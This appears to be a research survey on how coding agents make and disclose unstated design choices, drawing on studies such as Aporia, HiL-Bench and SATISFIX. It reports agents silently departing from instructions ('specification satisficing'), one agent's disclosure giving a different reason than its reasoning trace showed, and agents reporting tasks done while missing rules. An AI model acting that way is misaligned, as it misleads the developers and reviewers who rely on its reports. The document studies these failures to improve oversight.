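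Participants found 88.5% of the errors in code they had written alone, 80% in code they had produced with the chatbot and 66.9% in code they had never seen. They took about 30 seconds longer to check the chatbot code than their own, but the chatbot had saved them about 10 minutes of writing, so on this evidence alone using it looks worthwhile. However, the tasks were single methods, and participants checked the code in the same session as the writing. One participant described approving the generated code with "tests pass, zap, done" and leaving the rest to "my future self".

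In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap with a coding agent. They asked 54 computer science students to build a variation of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Half used an agent that edited their files, and the others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent group finished faster and more accurately but did much worse on questions about their own code, even though the agent had shown them every diff and summarized its work.

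Both groups then had to add features with only the chatbot to help. The agent group did slightly better, apparently because it started with better code. When the researchers controlled for the quality of that code, the agent group did worse. This gives some support to both sides of the dispute, because good code partly made up for poor understanding, but poor understanding still hurt the group's performance.

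Other results are mixed. In an experiment by Shen and Tamkin, summarized by Oertel and colleagues, 52 developers learned an unfamiliar library, and those with AI help scored lower on a quiz afterwards. Another experiment, by Alakmeh and colleagues with 21 participants, found no major difference. None of these experiments followed a team that maintained a system for a year, the situation the critics and the Claude Code team disagree about.

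### Whether explanations help reviewers

An explanation can make a reviewer more confident without making them better at finding mistakes. Research on code review hasn't ruled this out, so it isn't clear that agents should explain more.

The most direct study is *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), an online experiment with 34 participants. An AI tool recommended accepting or rejecting a code change, with varying amounts of explanation. More explanation raised participants' trust in the tool, but those who trusted it more weren't more likely to follow its advice. Participants who saw the fullest explanations rejected the advice more often, perhaps because the explanations gave them reasoning they could dispute. The experiment can't show whether they were right to reject it, because it didn't compare correct recommendations with flawed ones.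 The paper proposes a larger experiment that would make this comparison.

The students' results in Balepur and colleagues' experiment are not encouraging either. The six who asked the agent to explain the code answered 64% of the comprehension questions correctly, about the same as those who pasted the task's requirements into the prompt (65%). Students whose code had a higher proportion of comments understood it less well. The seven who accepted changes file by file scored 78%, but they already knew more about web programming. All the comparisons are exploratory, and the groups are tiny.

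No study here tested a short list of decisions and assumptions, but such a list may help reviewers more than a general explanation does. A reviewer can check and act on "Each of the four processes keeps its own rate", whereas "uses an efficient caching strategy" mainly encourages approval. Until someone runs the experiment, it makes sense to keep disclosures short and fill them with specific statements that a reviewer can check and act on.

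### Sorting the choices

The Claude Code team's classifier sorts whole pull requests by risk. The same idea can apply to single choices, with four questions to ask about each. Nobody seems to have tested this procedure, but each question is based on a way choices go wrong.

1. Did the request settle it? The project's written rules count as part of the request. If the agent did as told, it has nothing to explain. If it departed from an instruction, it should report that, however minor the departure seems.
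2. Would a test reveal a bad choice? If so, the agent can name the test and move on. It has to be a test of the consequence that matters, since code can pass its tests and still break a requirement, as in the audit by Yao and colleagues.
3. Does it touch data, money or security? A one-line change can do so as easily as a large one.
4. How costly would it be to reverse in six months? Changing the code may be the cheap part. Stored data, other programs that have come to depend on the choice, and sales already made are harder to change back.

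A choice needs a full entry if the request left it open, no test would reveal a problem, and it either affects data, money or security or would be hard to reverse. The entry should give the decision, the assumption behind it, the consequence and any alternatives the agent rejected. If the effects might be irreversible, the agent should ask before it writes the code. Choices that are easy to reverse and affect nothing sensitive can go without an entry, or get a one-line entry if a maintainer is likely to wonder about them.

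In the exchange-rate example, the request settled only that there should be a cache. Suppose customers pay the price they see:

| Choice | Would the 42 tests reveal a problem? | What is at stake | Reversing it later | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the old rate without limit in an outage | No, the stand-in provider always answers | Money on every sale | Easy in the code, impossible for past sales | Ask first |
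| Wait an hour after a failed call | No, for the same reason | Money, because it prolongs the use of an old rate | Same | Include in the same question |
| Keep a separate copy in each process | No, they run in one process | Customers see different prices | Requires a shared cache | Full entry |
| Keep a rate for 60 minutes | No, a test can't tell whether 60 is right | Money, if rates move quickly | Easy in the code, impossible for past sales | Full entry, but a short one |
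| Function names | Not applicable | Nothing | Easy | No entry |

If the provider is down for just two minutes, from 9:59 to 10:01, a process that fetched its rate at 9:00 will fail to refresh it at 10:00 and, because of the hour's wait, keep using it until 11:00. A reviewer who knew only that the code "handles outages" would be unlikely to guess this.

If the page only shows rough prices to tourists, no money depends on the rate, and two lines would cover everything in the table. An agent that doesn't know which kind of page it is working on should assume that money is at stake, because an unnecessary question does the developer less harm than a bad answer that nobody sees.

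The agent will often decide which choices to explain, but it can't explain one it never noticed. A team can reduce this problem by listing in advance the kinds of choices it always wants explained. Asking "How old can data get?", "What happens when an outside service fails?" and "What happens when several copies of the program run at once?" would have brought up every important choice in the example. A list of sensitive files is less reliable, because a change described as a speed improvement can alter prices from a file nobody thought to list.

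### What each reader needs

The person who requested the work may be the only one who knows whether an old price is acceptable, and may not read code. They need the consequence in plain terms and a question to answer: "If the provider goes down, customers will keep paying the last rate we fetched, however old it is. Should we stop selling after some limit?" If the agent instead describes this choice as an in-process cache with no expiry on failure, it is unlikely to get a useful reply.

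A reviewer has to decide whether the change is safe to merge. In Anthropic's *ai in the pr review loop*, automated passes look for defects, while people judge whether the change does what the plan intended and whether the risk is acceptable. A reviewer can't judge either from a test count. For the cache, the reviewer needs to know where the code handles a failed call, that no test covers it, and that the agent assumed an old rate was better than no rate. It also helps to know which assumptions the agent checked, since a note like "Four processes, from the settings file" takes a few seconds to confirm.

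A maintainer who considers changing the 60-minute timeout a year later needs to know the reason for it, if there was one, and the conditions under which that reason holds. If the agent wrote "The provider's contract allows 10 calls an hour", the maintainer can rule out a 5-minute timeout, which could mean 48 calls an hour. The maintainer who reads "Default, no alternative considered" instead knows to check the contract and then choose freely. Rejected alternatives matter too, because a maintainer who knows why the agent turned down a shared cache can tell whether the objection still applies.

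A later agent usually starts without the conversation behind the code, so it may remove an awkward piece that is there for a reason. *Beyond the 'Diff'* gives the example of old delay loops and apparently redundant checks that guard against rare timing faults, which an agent can remove without failing any tests. The reason needs to be recorded where the agent will look before it edits the code. The agent also needs to know how far to trust that record, since agents readily follow outdated instructions, as they did with the stale test command. Each entry should have a date, separate what someone confirmed from what the first agent assumed, and say when it applies, for example "only while the service runs as four processes on one machine".

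## Settling decisions before the code is written

In the exchange-rate example, one choice was worth asking about before the agent wrote any code: what customers pay when the provider is down. To settle such a choice in advance, the agent can ask about it or write a plan for the developer to approve, or the developer can write a fuller specification.

### Questions, plans and specifications

Questions take the least effort from the developer if the agent asks the right ones. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, note that Claude Code has an AskUserQuestion tool and that Codex and Cursor have interactive modes, but that agents rarely use these features at the right time.

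When an agent writes a plan first, the developer reviews its decisions before any code exists. Claude Code has a Plan Mode for this. Kiro, an assistant from Amazon Web Services, goes further by maintaining design documents that developers can review alongside the code.

A specification states what the software must do, and often how the team will check it. In spec-driven development, developers build from a specification with an agent. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (Claudino, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes how the main tools organize this work. Kiro separates requirements, design and tasks. GitHub's Spec Kit takes the developer from a specification to a plan, then to a task list and the code. OpenSpec keeps proposals, specifications, designs, tasks and an archive. All three supply templates, but a developer can fill in every section and still leave out the important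 assumptions.

To find out what a good specification contains, Claudino and colleagues scored 114 open-source projects on ten qualities, such as completeness and consistency, and studied the best examples of each. They derived 40 practices from these examples and showed them to 15 practitioners. Several of the practices concern unstated choices. One is to put a "NEEDS CLARIFICATION" marker wherever nobody has decided yet, so that the agent doesn't decide by default. Another is to give limits as numbers, together with the conditions under which they apply. One project promised query results within 5 seconds for networks of up to 500 devices, which leaves much less for the agent to decide than "fast" would. One practitioner's team writes "must" rather than "should" because an agent may treat "should" as optional.

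Writing down what should happen when an outside service fails would have helped most with the exchange rate. Eleven of the 15 practitioners agreed with this practice. One who disagreed said that "an agent will typically ask what you want to do when something fails". The agent in the example didn't ask, and the benchmarks below suggest that this is normal.

Weak evidence links better specifications to better software. In the top third of projects by specification score, 11.8% of commits were bug fixes, compared with 20.4% in the bottom third. However, an automated scanner found about the same number of bugs per line in both groups. The top third also had a median of 12.5 contributors, against 3 in the bottom third, so the scores may partly reflect how large and well organized a project already was.

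### A choice that disappears in a plan

*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented scenario to show how a developer can approve a decision without noticing it. The developer is building a website for reviewing conference papers and asks an agent to restrict who can see what on each paper's page. The agent returns a long plan, with one line stating that authors should not see who reviewed their paper, to ensure blind review.

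The line sounds sensible, but it commits the conference to single-blind review, in which reviewers know who wrote the paper. The developer wanted double-blind review, in which neither side knows who the other is. The line doesn't show that there was a choice to make, and it's easiest to just accept a long plan. The outage rule in a plan for the exchange-rate cache could be just as easy to miss, in a line such as "On provider error, fall back to the last known rate."

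Kasibatla and colleagues built a system called Aporia that presents such decisions one at a time. In the scenario, it asks "Should reviewer identities be hidden from authors?" The question reminds the developer that authors' names should be hidden from reviewers as well, and the developer adds this in a comment. (Aporia never asked about double-blind review. The question helped because it made the developer stop and think about blinding.)

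Aporia runs inside a code editor and uses three instances of Claude Code. The developer types a goal, and the first instance generates yes/no questions about it, shown five at a time. Each question comes with an argument for each answer and links to the relevant code. The answers go into an editable list called the Decision Bank, where the developer can also add decisions that the questions didn't cover. The second instance writes a suite of tests for each decision. When the developer is satisfied with the list, the third instance writes the code and runs the tests against it. In early trials, participants had to write out an answer to every question. This proved too much work, so the questions became yes/no with an optional comment.

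Six professional programmers and eight students then tried Aporia. Each spent 25 minutes on one task with Aporia and 25 minutes on another with ordinary Claude Code, and half started with Aporia. Both tools ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. One task was the access-control problem from the scenario, and the other was to suggest suitable reviewers for a paper.

Participants made 2.99 times as many decisions with Aporia as with Claude Code. This is partly because Aporia keeps asking questions, and the researchers also had to use their judgement to count decisions in the Claude Code chats. Participants' beliefs about their own code are better evidence. After each task, they described the policies the code implemented, without access to it. One wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but the code let them open the PDF of any paper. The code contradicted 4.7% of the policies participants described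 after using Aporia and 12.1% after using Claude Code. They described ten or eleven policies on average, so this is roughly one false belief for every two people with Aporia and slightly more than one per person with Claude Code.

The researchers also counted behaviour that was in the code but missing from the participant's description, such as the agent sorting a list of reviewers alphabetically. This is the closest measure of unstated choices. The average count was 1.71 with Aporia and 2.57 with Claude Code, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.124). Fourteen people are too few to settle whether Aporia helps with choices that never come up as questions.

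Participants also rated their confidence in the code before and after answering detailed survey questions about its design. The two ratings were strongly correlated with Aporia (0.70), but only weakly and not significantly with Claude Code (0.26). Some participants seem to have first thought about the design when they took the survey after the Claude Code task. One realized while filling it in that "I was not careful enough to approve the plan."

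Participants rated the Decision Bank highest, at 4.4 out of 5, and gave the test suites 3.3. Eleven of the fourteen said they didn't always engage with the tests that either tool produced, so a short list of decisions seems more likely to get read than the tests that enforce those decisions. The two tasks were deliberately full of open decisions, and Kasibatla and colleagues don't claim that the method suits bug fixes or other small, well-defined jobs.

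### Whether agents notice what is missing

Aporia is designed to ask questions, but an ordinary agent first has to notice that something is missing. Researchers test this by removing information from a complete task and seeing whether the agent asks for it. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an early experiment of this kind, found that the models of the time didn't ask unless the prompt told them to. When they did ask, their success rate rose by up to 74%.

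Trinh and colleagues had the agent decide when to ask questions. They took 300 tasks, half coding problems and half database queries, and had experts create three to five gaps in each by removing information or making it ambiguous or contradictory. One task didn't say what value a parser should return when it fails. The agent could question a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about the gaps. A task counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

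| Model | Queries solved with full information | Queries solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Coding tasks solved with full information | Coding tasks solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
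| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |

The scoring is strict, because one unresolved gap fails the task. An agent with a 60% chance of finding each of four gaps would find all four only about 13% of the time. On the coding tasks, none of the four models in the table asked about more than 37% of the gaps, and in most cases close to half or more of their questions didn't address any gap. Newer models have since replaced all four.

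More recent models don't usually ask for clarification either. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 command-line tasks. One version was complete, and each of the others left the goal, the context or a constraint vague or missing. They ran five models in four harnesses, for 20,160 runs. When the request was incomplete, agents asked for clarification in only 8.5% to 10.7% of runs under three of the harnesses, including Codex, and in 26.6% under the fourth, NullClaw.

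The results for missing constraints are the most worrying for anyone who relies on a report that the task is done. When the request left out a rule, such as a ban on reading protected data, agents finished 77.5% of the tasks, about the same as with the complete request (77.0%). But 95.3% of the runs broke the rules of the original task, and every finished run was among them. An agent can hardly follow a rule that nobody gave it, so this doesn't show carelessness. It does show that agents can finish normally without a sign that anything was missing. They also asked so rarely in these cases that Huang and colleagues estimate a full answer to every request for clarification would have raised compliance by only 4.7 percentage points. (Nobody actually answered. For runs in which the agent asked, they substituted its results on the complete version of the task.)

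Agents do better when someone tells them to ask questions. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from real jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent could ask a simulated client unlimited questions, then had to build the software without further help. In a separate run starting from the same conversation, it had to answer questions about what the client wanted. Of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra did best. Its software passed every acceptance test in 67 tasks, and it scored 87.5% on the questions. GLM-5.3 Flash did worst at building, passing every test in 39 tasks, and scored 73.2% on the questions.

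For two of the cheaper models, Li and colleagues also varied how much the agent could find out:

| Model | Tasks passed without asking | After questioning the client | With complete requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 49 | 75 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 39 | 71 |

Questions help, but the agents stopped asking too early. By the end of a typical conversation, the client had fully disclosed only 33.6% to 53.7% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. The agents usually understood the requirements that were fully disclosed. They described 2.8% to 6.4% of these incorrectly and another 2.4% to 14.9% incompletely. Even when an agent described a requirement correctly, its code failed the matching tests about one time in ten.

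Agents also ask unnecessary questions. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf, 53% of the 609 questions concerned something the user had already said, and only 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compared what coding agents worked out before coding with a checklist of what they needed to know. Claude Code and Codex did best on the intent and scope of a request. Codex covered only 41.9% of the points about what the data means and which rules it must obey, and 42.0% of those about code structure. The maximum age of an exchange rate would be one of the points about data rules.

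Part of the reason may be that vendors and users cast these models as helpful assistants. In *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, the blogger ezyang points out that a newly hired senior engineer would spend time reading documents and talking to people before writing code, but a user who wants a helpful assistant would find it odd if it did the same. Training can change this behavior. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a fairly small model for finding gaps with well-aimed questions, it got better at asking and solved more tasks, including in a domain it hadn't trained on.

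### Finding a question worth asking

An agent that asks "Is there anything else I should know?" rarely gets a useful answer, because the developer doesn't know what the agent is about to assume. It works better for the agent to construct a case in which two readings of the request lead to different behaviour, and ask what should happen. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* as a way to find ambiguity before deployment, though they don't test it. They argue that people can often judge a concrete case more easily than they can state the general rule behind it.

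Take the request to cache the exchange rate. On one reading, the service should always show a price, however old the rate is. On the other, it should never sell at a rate that is too old. As long as the provider is up, the two look the same, so the case has to include an outage. The agent can use the three-hour one from the original example and ask:

> If the rate provider goes down at 9:59 and a customer pays at 12:30, our last rate may be from 9:00. Should the customer pay at that rate, or should we pause sales until we have a new one?

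Someone who doesn't know what a cache is could answer this question. If the answer is "An old rate is fine for up to 90 minutes, and after that we pause," the developer has a rule that was missing from the request, and the agent can turn it into a test.

The answer also affects a choice the agent hadn't asked about, the hour's wait after a failed call. That wait can keep a process on its 9:00 rate until 11:00, as in the earlier two-minute outage. Under the new rule, the process would stop selling at 10:30, so a two-minute outage would stop its sales for half an hour. The processes should therefore retry much sooner. If each retried once a minute, the four processes would make at most 240 calls an hour during an outage, well below the 1,200 an hour the service made before it had a cache.

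A second case covers whether each process keeps its own copy of the exchange rate or all of them share one. Say an item costs €100, one process has a rate of 1.10 dollars to the euro, and another has 1.12. A customer reloading the page could see the price go from $110 to $112 and back to $110. With a shared copy, the price could change when the rate is refreshed, but it wouldn't jump back a moment later. The agent can describe these price jumps to the developer and ask whether they are acceptable. The 90-minute rule makes the question more pressing, because with separate copies one process could refuse a sale while another accepts it.

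If nobody can construct a case in which the readings give different results, the agent has nothing to ask. For example, the choice between two names for the same function never changes a price. The agent also shouldn't ask how many processes the service runs, since it can read that in the settings. Even a difference in behaviour doesn't always need a decision. *Specifications* (2024), an earlier paper, proposed generating several programs from one request and showing the user where they differ. It gives the example of two driving routes that take the same time, either of which correctly answers a request for the fastest one.

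The person also has to be able to judge the case. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) compared questions that a user could answer from the full description of a software problem with questions that the user couldn't. The answerable ones tended to concern behaviour that people can observe. Their example of a question too technical for a typical user is "What is the internal state of the cache manager?" They then trained a small model to ask relevant, answerable questions. A coding agent solved as many tasks with this model's questions as with GPT-5's, although the small model asked an average of only 3.0 questions per task, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.

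Software can help find conflicting readings. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), a language model translated each of 64 requirements for a dialysis machine into formal logic five times, and a solver (a program that reasons about logical statements) checked whether the versions agreed. The versions disagreed for 12 of the requirements. One problem was an overlap between two rules for detecting air in the line, one for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and the other for "200 to 400". A flow of exactly 200 falls under both, so the engineers have to decide how to handle it.

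But a model's repeated attempts can all agree on one reading of a request that allows several. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) describes a programming exercise that takes two words but doesn't specify the result when the second is empty. Most of the specifications the model wrote in one formal language required the answer "true", while most of those it wrote in another required "false". Anyone who had used only one of the languages could have concluded that the task was clear. For the same reason, an agent that produces five similar caches hasn't shown that the request allows only one kind of cache.

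Asking a model to list ambiguities and their possible readings gives mixed results. In *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition* (2026), models had to quote an ambiguous phrase, give two interpretations and write a question about it. Of 172 reports on a data-analysis task, 38 were useful, 79 partly useful and 55 off-target. A developer reading them unfiltered would have gone through four or five, on average, to find a useful one. Requiring a concrete case in which the two interpretations lead to different outcomes should remove some of the off-target reports, because an agent can't construct such a case when the answer to its question wouldn't change the result. Nobody seems to have tested this requirement with coding agents.

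### Obvious questions, unread plans and late choices

Developers can tire of an agent's questions. Four of the fourteen participants in the Aporia study found some questions irrelevant, and one of them called various questions "too detailed" or "too obvious". Another admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some. Yes/no questions probably encourage this, because "yes" is usually the answer that lets the work continue. A question that offers two behaviours to choose between, like the one about the outage, at least has no default to click. It may also help to ask for the developer's own judgement before showing the agent's recommendation, which Krentsel and colleagues raise as a topic for research.

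The simplest protection is to ask less often. Several Aporia users said they would want it for critical work or when they were unsure what they wanted, but would prefer an ordinary agent for small edits. The sorting described earlier also limits questions about individual choices, since the agent interrupts only when a choice's effects might be irreversible.

Plans and specifications fail mostly because people don't read them. One practitioner told Claudino and colleagues in an interview that "nobody will be interested in reading all the things that agents created". A longer plan makes the problem worse, even if the extra text explains the agent's choices. A better plan would start with the few decisions the developer hasn't made yet, each illustrated by a case with two possible outcomes. The developer would settle those one by one, then approve the rest as a whole. *Capturing Design Intent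 Before The Code* (Krijgsman, Maillette de Buy Wenniger and Maathuis, 2026) describes a similar tool, which takes engineers through decision records field by field and challenges their assumptions before any code exists. The paper evaluates the documents the tool produces but doesn't report whether engineers notice more when they use it.

Some choices come up only after the agent has started work. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without access to the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. This suggests that an agent should keep asking questions as it works, but Li and colleagues found that agents did worse when they could ask throughout coding than when they asked everything first. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 26 tasks instead of 49, and GLM-5.3 Flash passed 13 instead of 39. Li and colleagues suspect that the agents mixed up old assumptions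 with new answers.

The two results are compatible, because agents could read the project's files before asking questions in the second experiment but not in the first. For now, the best order seems to be for the agent to read the relevant code and data, ask its questions, and then start writing. Li and colleagues tested the timing with only two low-cost models, so stronger models may cope better with interruptions.

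Even a careful agent will miss something. Suppose it learns halfway through that the provider stamps each rate with a time, and that the rate fetched at 9:00 was 20 minutes old. The developer's 90-minute limit could run from 8:40 or from 9:00. If a customer tries to pay at 10:20 during an outage, the sale is paused if the limit runs from 8:40 but goes through if it runs from 9:00.

If the developer is available, the agent can ask about that customer. If not, Krentsel and colleagues recommend limiting the agent to reversible actions and requiring explicit approval for the rest. The agent could implement the stricter reading, since a developer can easily change it before the merge, and list the choice as an assumption in its disclosure. It should not deploy the code, because the company can't easily reverse a sale once a customer has paid.

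## Asking for assumptions and rejected alternatives

When the agent in the exchange-rate example counts the 90 minutes from the provider's timestamp, it makes an assumption that the developer should see before the merge. It also makes choices that never come up as questions, such as keeping a separate copy of the rate in each process. Several engineers and researchers want agents to disclose such choices along with the code. Hardly anyone has tested a complete disclosure form, but experiments have tested parts of the idea, and their results depended a lot on how and when someone asked.

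### A form with six fields

*Lore* has the most detailed version of the proposal. It adds labelled lines to the commit message for the constraints behind a change, the rejected alternatives, the author's confidence, how easy the change is to reverse, and what the author did and did not test. Its example is a fix for a program that drops users' sessions when their logins expire. One line reads "Rejected: Extend token TTL to 24h | security policy violation", meaning the author considered letting logins last a full day, but a security rule forbade it. Another is a warning to later developers that the code catches a wide range of errors on purpose. *Lore* suggests a six-month trial in which two teams work on the same project and only one uses the format, but it has no results yet.

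*The Missing Layer in Agent Code Review*, a blog post by a former engineer at Amazon Web Services, has a shorter template that covers the goal, the decisions and the option each was chosen over, the assumptions, and the areas at risk. Another post, *Why is Your Codebase Like This?*, argues that the assumptions are the most valuable part, because code tends to go bad when an assumption behind it stops being true and nobody remembers what it was.

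A form that combines these proposals needs six fields for each choice:

1. The decision, described by what the program now does.
2. What the task said about it. This shows whether the agent filled a gap or departed from an instruction.
3. The assumption behind the decision, and how the agent checked it. "Not checked" is a perfectly good answer.
4. The alternatives the agent considered, and why it turned each one down. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping rejected alternatives "when the system represented them", so an agent that considered none should write "none considered".
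5. What goes wrong if the assumption is false, and for whom.
6. How hard the choice is to reverse, including its effects on stored data and on sales already made.

Suppose the developer has settled the outage rule, but the separate copies never came up. The agent could fill in the form for them badly or well:

| Field | Vague answer | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Added efficient in-memory caching | Each of the four processes keeps its own copy of the rate |
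| What the task said | Implemented as requested | To cache the lookup. Nothing about whether all customers must see the same rate |
| Assumption and check | Assumes a standard setup | Two customers may see different rates at the same moment. Not checked |
| Alternatives | Other approaches were less suitable | One cache shared by all four processes. Rejected because every lookup would need a trip over the network and one more component could fail |
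| If the assumption is false | Minor inconsistencies | A customer who reloads the page can see a price go from $110 to $112 and back. In an outage, one process can refuse a sale that another accepts |
| Reversing it | Easy | Easy in the code, with no stored data to convert. Sales already made at different rates stay as they are |

The vague answers are all more or less true, but they would be just as true if the agent had built the shared cache, so a reviewer learns nothing about the choice from them.

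The 60-minute setting needs a shorter entry: "Default, no alternative considered. Assumes rates are under 30 minutes old when we fetch them. The one we saw was 20 minutes old." If that assumption is false, the process can stop selling even though the provider is still up. Suppose it fetches a rate at 9:00 that the provider stamped at 8:25. The rate reaches the 90-minute limit at 9:55, but the process doesn't fetch another until 10:00, so it stops selling for five minutes. An agent that noticed this while filling in the form could make the process fetch the next rate sooner.

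### Specification satisficing

The outage rule is different because the developer gave an instruction. An agent may depart from an instruction without regarding this as a mistake. Wang and Zhang (2026) study one form of this in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*. They call it specification satisficing, after Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough.

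Their formal definition compares two sets of premises. Let D be the task description, and let B be the agent's own premises when it commits to a choice, which include what it took from D and any conclusions it has drawn since. The agent satisfices on a requirement if it meets three conditions:

1. It considered a choice that meets the requirement given D.
2. It committed to another choice it had considered, which does not meet the requirement given D.
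3. It accepted that choice, because the choice does meet the requirement given B.

The agent's reason is the part of B that the third condition requires and that doesn't follow from D. Wang and Zhang distinguish four types of reason. In the invented examples below, the agent considered pausing sales at 90 minutes, as the developer wanted, but did something else. The counts show how many choices two models reported across 113 tasks when prompted with Wang and Zhang's method.

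| Type of reason | What the agent concludes | Invented example | GPT-5.6-Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reinterpretation | The requirement can mean something else, which the code does meet | "Pause sales" could mean showing a warning at checkout | 36 | 77 |
| Narrowed scope | Some cases the requirement covers won't come up | The provider is never down that long | 22 | 95 |
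| Lowered standard | A weaker version is good enough | Checking the rate's age once an hour will do | 19 | 32 |
| Perceived conflict | The requirement clashes with another one, so a weaker version is justified | The shop has to stay open, so a note in the log will do | 13 | 23 |

The main example comes from cattrs, a Python library that converts dictionaries into objects with typed fields. The agent had to add a feature that keeps successfully converted fields when others fail. A method called `refine` should then take new data and fix the failed fields "while preserving structured fields", meaning those already converted. If field `a` converted, `b` and `c` failed, and the new data has values for `a` and `b`, `refine` should fix `b` and leave `a` alone.

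The agent, running on DeepSeek V4 Flash, first considered doing that. But c had no new value, so it would have lost its original error. The agent wanted to keep that error, although the task didn't require it, so it switched to merging the whole original input with the new data, which lets the new data overwrite a. In its reasoning, the agent called this "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The code failed two of 69 tests, and the task counted as failed.

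### Asking the agent for advice on the task

Telling an agent in this position to look for mistakes may not help, because it has already accepted the choice. Wang and Zhang's method, SATISFIX, instead has the agent report where it concluded that it could handle a requirement differently from what the text states. The agent gets this request just before it writes code, in a message presented as coming from the task's maintainers, who wrote the description and may revise it. In each case, the agent gives the requirement, its choice and its reason. Because it is now advising on the description, it has a reason to report choices that seem fine, which a developer working to a fixed description would not have.

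SATISFIX then puts the agent back in the developer's role and tells it that the description won't change. The agent lists the alternatives to each choice it reported and plans how to check the choice against the task and the project, without deciding anything yet. In a last message, SATISFIX tells the agent to carry out the plan, settle each choice and finish the task.

In the cattrs task, the agent reported that merging the data violated a strict reading of the requirement. It then reread the requirement and changed its plan. Its revised code applied the new data only to the failed fields and still kept the error for c, so the agent had never needed to choose between applying the data and keeping the error. All 69 tests passed.

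Wang and Zhang ran SATISFIX on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks. With GPT-5.6-Luna, the average pass rate over four runs rose from 44.25% to 50.22%, and the cost per task rose from $0.64 to $0.90. Self-Refine, an older method in which the model criticizes and revises its own work over several rounds, reached 46.24% and cost $2.02 per task. SATISFIX also raised pass rates for DeepSeek V4 Flash (from 53.32% to 57.08%) and Qwen3.8-27B (from 42.26% to 47.79%), as well as in a second harness and on a second benchmark.

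With GPT-5.6-Luna, most of the improvement came from the 61 tasks in which the agent reported satisficing and then reconsidered it. The agent passed 55.7% of these, compared with 47.1% without the method. On the other 52 tasks, the pass rates were nearly the same (42.3% with the method and 40.9% without). This is what one would expect if the reports themselves caused the improvement.

### What the ablation says about wording

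To find out which parts mattered, Wang and Zhang removed them in turn and ran each variant once with GPT-5.6-Luna:

| Variant | Tasks passed, of 113 | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 56 | 49.6% |
| Adviser's report, but no recheck | 54 | 47.8% |
| An instruction to reread the task and look for mistakes | 50 | 44.2% |
| Direct question without the adviser role, then the recheck | 49 | 43.4% |
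| No intervention | 49 | 43.4% |

Asking the agent directly for the same information, namely where it had concluded that it could handle a requirement differently, did no better than leaving it alone. The adviser role therefore seems to account for most of the gain. The recheck made a difference of only two tasks.

A gap of seven tasks is about six percentage points, and the unmodified agent's pass rate had a standard deviation of about three points between runs. Luck could explain part of a seven-task gap between two single runs, and could easily explain all of a two-task gap. The four-run averages are much stronger evidence that the whole method works than the ablation is for any one part of it. Wang and Zhang also tried only one direct wording, on one model. They counted reported choices only for the full method, so it isn't clear whether the direct question produced fewer reports or just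 less useful ones.

The study measures whether the final code passed its tests, but an agent could give a false reason for its original choice and still fix the code after rereading a requirement. Something like this may have happened in the cattrs task. In its report, as quoted in the paper, the agent attributed the choice to an ambiguous requirement and the simplicity of merging, but its reasoning trace shows that it switched because it wanted to keep the error for c. The report was good enough to get the code fixed, but a maintainer reading it a year later would not have learned why the agent had preferred merging.

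The method can also lower the pass rate. In the 36 tasks where DeepSeek V4 Flash reported three or more cases of satisficing, it passed 44.4% with the method and 54.2% without it. In the 68 tasks where it reported one or two, it passed 67.6% with the method and 51.1% without it. Wang and Zhang suggest that a plan built on many such choices is hard to repair all at once. If so, going through a long list a few items at a time might help, though they didn't test this.

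### A truthful version of the request

The first SATISFIX message is untrue. No maintainer sent it, and nobody intended to revise the task. In the next message, the agent receives an admission of this, an apology and confirmation that the task hasn't changed. Wang and Zhang acknowledge that they did not measure whether this affects how the agent treats later messages.

A benchmark's task descriptions are fixed, but a developer's request usually isn't. A developer who is willing to change the request can ask for the same advice honestly:

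> Before you write any code, tell me where this request needs to change. List each place where you plan to depart from it and each unspecified detail you had to decide. For each, give your plan and your reason. I'll update the request before you start.

The part about silence is an addition. SATISFIX covers only departures from what the task states, and the exchange-rate request included nothing about separate copies or 60 minutes. It isn't known whether the honest version works as well, but it gives the agent the same role and the same reason to report.

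Plain wording can be enough when the agent has only to report a conflict between two texts in front of it. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex in projects where the instruction file contradicted the existing code. With one added sentence, both agents reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs. (What happens when a team puts such a sentence in AGENTS.md is a subject of its own.)

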